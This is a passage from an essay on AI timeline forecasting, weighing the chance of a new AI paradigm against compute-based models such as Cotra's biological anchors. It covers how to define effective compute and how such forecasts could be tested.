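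The opposite possibility is that current architectures never reach AGI and no replacement arrives soon. *Biological anchors external review by Jennifer Lin* gives reasons why the architectures of 2022 might not scale to AGI. It also questions whether evolution provides an upper bound on the compute needed. To repeat evolution's search, a developer would need a space of possible designs that contains a successful one and is practical to search, and nobody knows how to specify such a space.

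These two possibilities shift a forecast in opposite directions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a compute-based model gives a 50% chance of AGI within ten years. Adding a 3% chance each year of discovering a new paradigm that needs much less compute raises that to 63%. If there is also a 20% chance that current methods can't reach AGI with any amount of compute, the total falls to 56%. Someone who considers both possibilities may end up close to the original number, with more weight on very early and very late dates.

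### When no amount of old compute is enough

Forethought's exception for a major paradigm shift led to a forum exchange about what effective compute means. One passage described such a shift as bringing massive progress without a significant increase in effective compute. A reader thought this was contradictory, because effective compute is defined as the amount of old-style compute that would give the same performance, so it must rise whenever capabilities do. The reader suggested that the increase was perhaps meant to be infinite, because no amount of compute would let the old method match the new one.

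The reply gave an example in which each doubling of compute under the new paradigm raises capabilities as much as a thousandfold increase does today. Progress could then exceed ten orders of magnitude when measured in compute under the old paradigm, though it might look like only one or two within the new one.

This example is extreme. Under the scaling formula, doubling compute with the new method is worth a thousandfold increase with the old one only if the new method's scaling exponent is about ten times as large, since 2^10 is about 1,000. The transformer's exponent was only 1.39 times the LSTM's. With physical compute growing 4.1× a year, effective compute would grow more than a millionfold a year measured against the old method, but still 4.1× a year measured against the new one, before counting any improvements researchers made to it.

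Both answers are correct for their own reference model, and they seem to contradict each other only because the reference changes partway through. A forecaster can avoid this by keeping to one reference model. But the numbers become less meaningful as that model ages, because nobody knows what a transformer would do with a trillion times today's compute.

On the transformer curve that Gundlach and colleagues fitted, halving the reducible loss takes about 1,700 times as much compute. As a new model's loss approaches the lowest loss possible on that curve, the compute a transformer would need to match it grows without limit. If the new model's loss is lower still, no amount of compute would let the transformer match it.

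A new architecture's compute-equivalent gain over the transformer can also depend on the task. For a suitable hybrid, the gain is about 1.5× on ordinary text but in theory infinite on a long enough shell game, in which the model must track an object through a series of swaps. A forecaster who wants one number has to decide which tasks matter for the milestone before comparing the architectures.

Forethought measures its speed-ups in years of AI progress at the recent pace, which avoids infinite values. This requires judging how much past improvement a new kind of ability is worth, and people could disagree widely about that.

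### The case for continuous progress

Those who expect continuous progress can accept that inventions are discrete. As critics of this view point out, the transformer was not a gradual adjustment of older networks. But the combined effect of many separate discoveries can still be smooth. Ten independent gains of 1.12× in a year multiply to about 3×, and the yearly trend would not show the individual steps.

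The transformer partly supports this view. Even the high estimate of its gain, 77×, equals only about four years of software progress at 3× a year, and adoption spread that gain over time. Ho and colleagues also found no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up.

Cotra also made an economic argument against the human lifetime anchor. If a transformative model needed little more compute than the largest runs of 2019, companies that could easily afford it would have trained one, or would at least be earning far more from AI. She therefore assigned no probability to requirements below 10^23 FLOP and reduced the probability of those up to 10^27, which removed about 30% of that anchor's distribution. She also doubted that AI's annual economic value would jump from hundreds of billions of dollars to hundreds of trillions without passing through the levels in between.

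This argument is strong against methods that need little compute and were already known in 2020, but Byrnes means one that nobody has found. The disagreement is about how useful early versions of the new method would be. If weak versions were useful, companies would notice them, invest and improve them publicly, as they did with the transformer. If the method did nothing impressive until most of its parts were in place, the trend would show little sign of it beforehand.

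Yudkowsky had made the related argument that some shift too large to fit into "algorithmic progress" would make the calculations in Cotra's report irrelevant. A defender of the report answered that it doesn't make most of the assumptions Yudkowsky attributed to it about how transformative AI will be developed. Astral Codex Ten finds that no such shift had occurred by early 2026. It identifies only two breaks in AI trends, one in the growth of training runs around 2010 and one in time horizons around 2024, when models began to reason at length before answering. It considers the second too small to count as the shift Yudkowsky predicted.

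Yudkowsky's reasoning about dates has held up better. He argued that AI would arrive before the 2050s because either deep learning would succeed sooner than Cotra thought or people would find something else in the meantime. So far the first looks right. Some forecasters question why one smooth relation between compute and performance should hold across very different algorithms. The record since 2020 contains only transformers and their close relatives, so it can't be used to settle that question.

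Continuous progress can still be fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, where every point is slightly higher than the one beside it but the slope is steep. Davidson's model has no break in its trends, yet in its main result AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs to all of them in about three years.

### What could be tested

Forecasts that include architecture in a rate of progress can be shown to be wrong. Cotra published her halving times and limits, and within five years her rates proved too slow for language models. But this test covers all algorithmic progress together, so it can't show whether she underestimated architecture, data or training methods. Controlled comparisons, such as the one between Olmo Hybrid and Olmo 3, can isolate architecture's contribution.

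An exception such as "absent a major paradigm shift" is untestable on its own. If progress turned out to be 30 times as fast as forecast, a defender could always say that a paradigm shift had occurred. Forecasters could make the exception testable by defining a paradigm shift in advance, for example as a new method whose scaling exponent is at least a quarter larger than the transformer's on the same data.

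A small team that reached AGI with little compute and no large body of training data would confirm Byrnes's prediction, but the absence of such a discovery is only weak evidence against it. If a forecaster is evenly split between a 10% and a 1% yearly chance of the discovery, five years without it lowers the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to 38%. Until such a discovery, taking Byrnes seriously mainly means adding some probability to early dates, and how much is a matter of judgement.

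Prediction markets would be more useful than they are now if traders could bet on whether, by a given date, a team will publish a design that matches its own well-tuned transformer with no more than a third of the compute, on the same data and at 10^23 FLOP or more. The price would bear directly on compute forecasts, and traders wouldn't have to agree on whether the new design was still a transformer.
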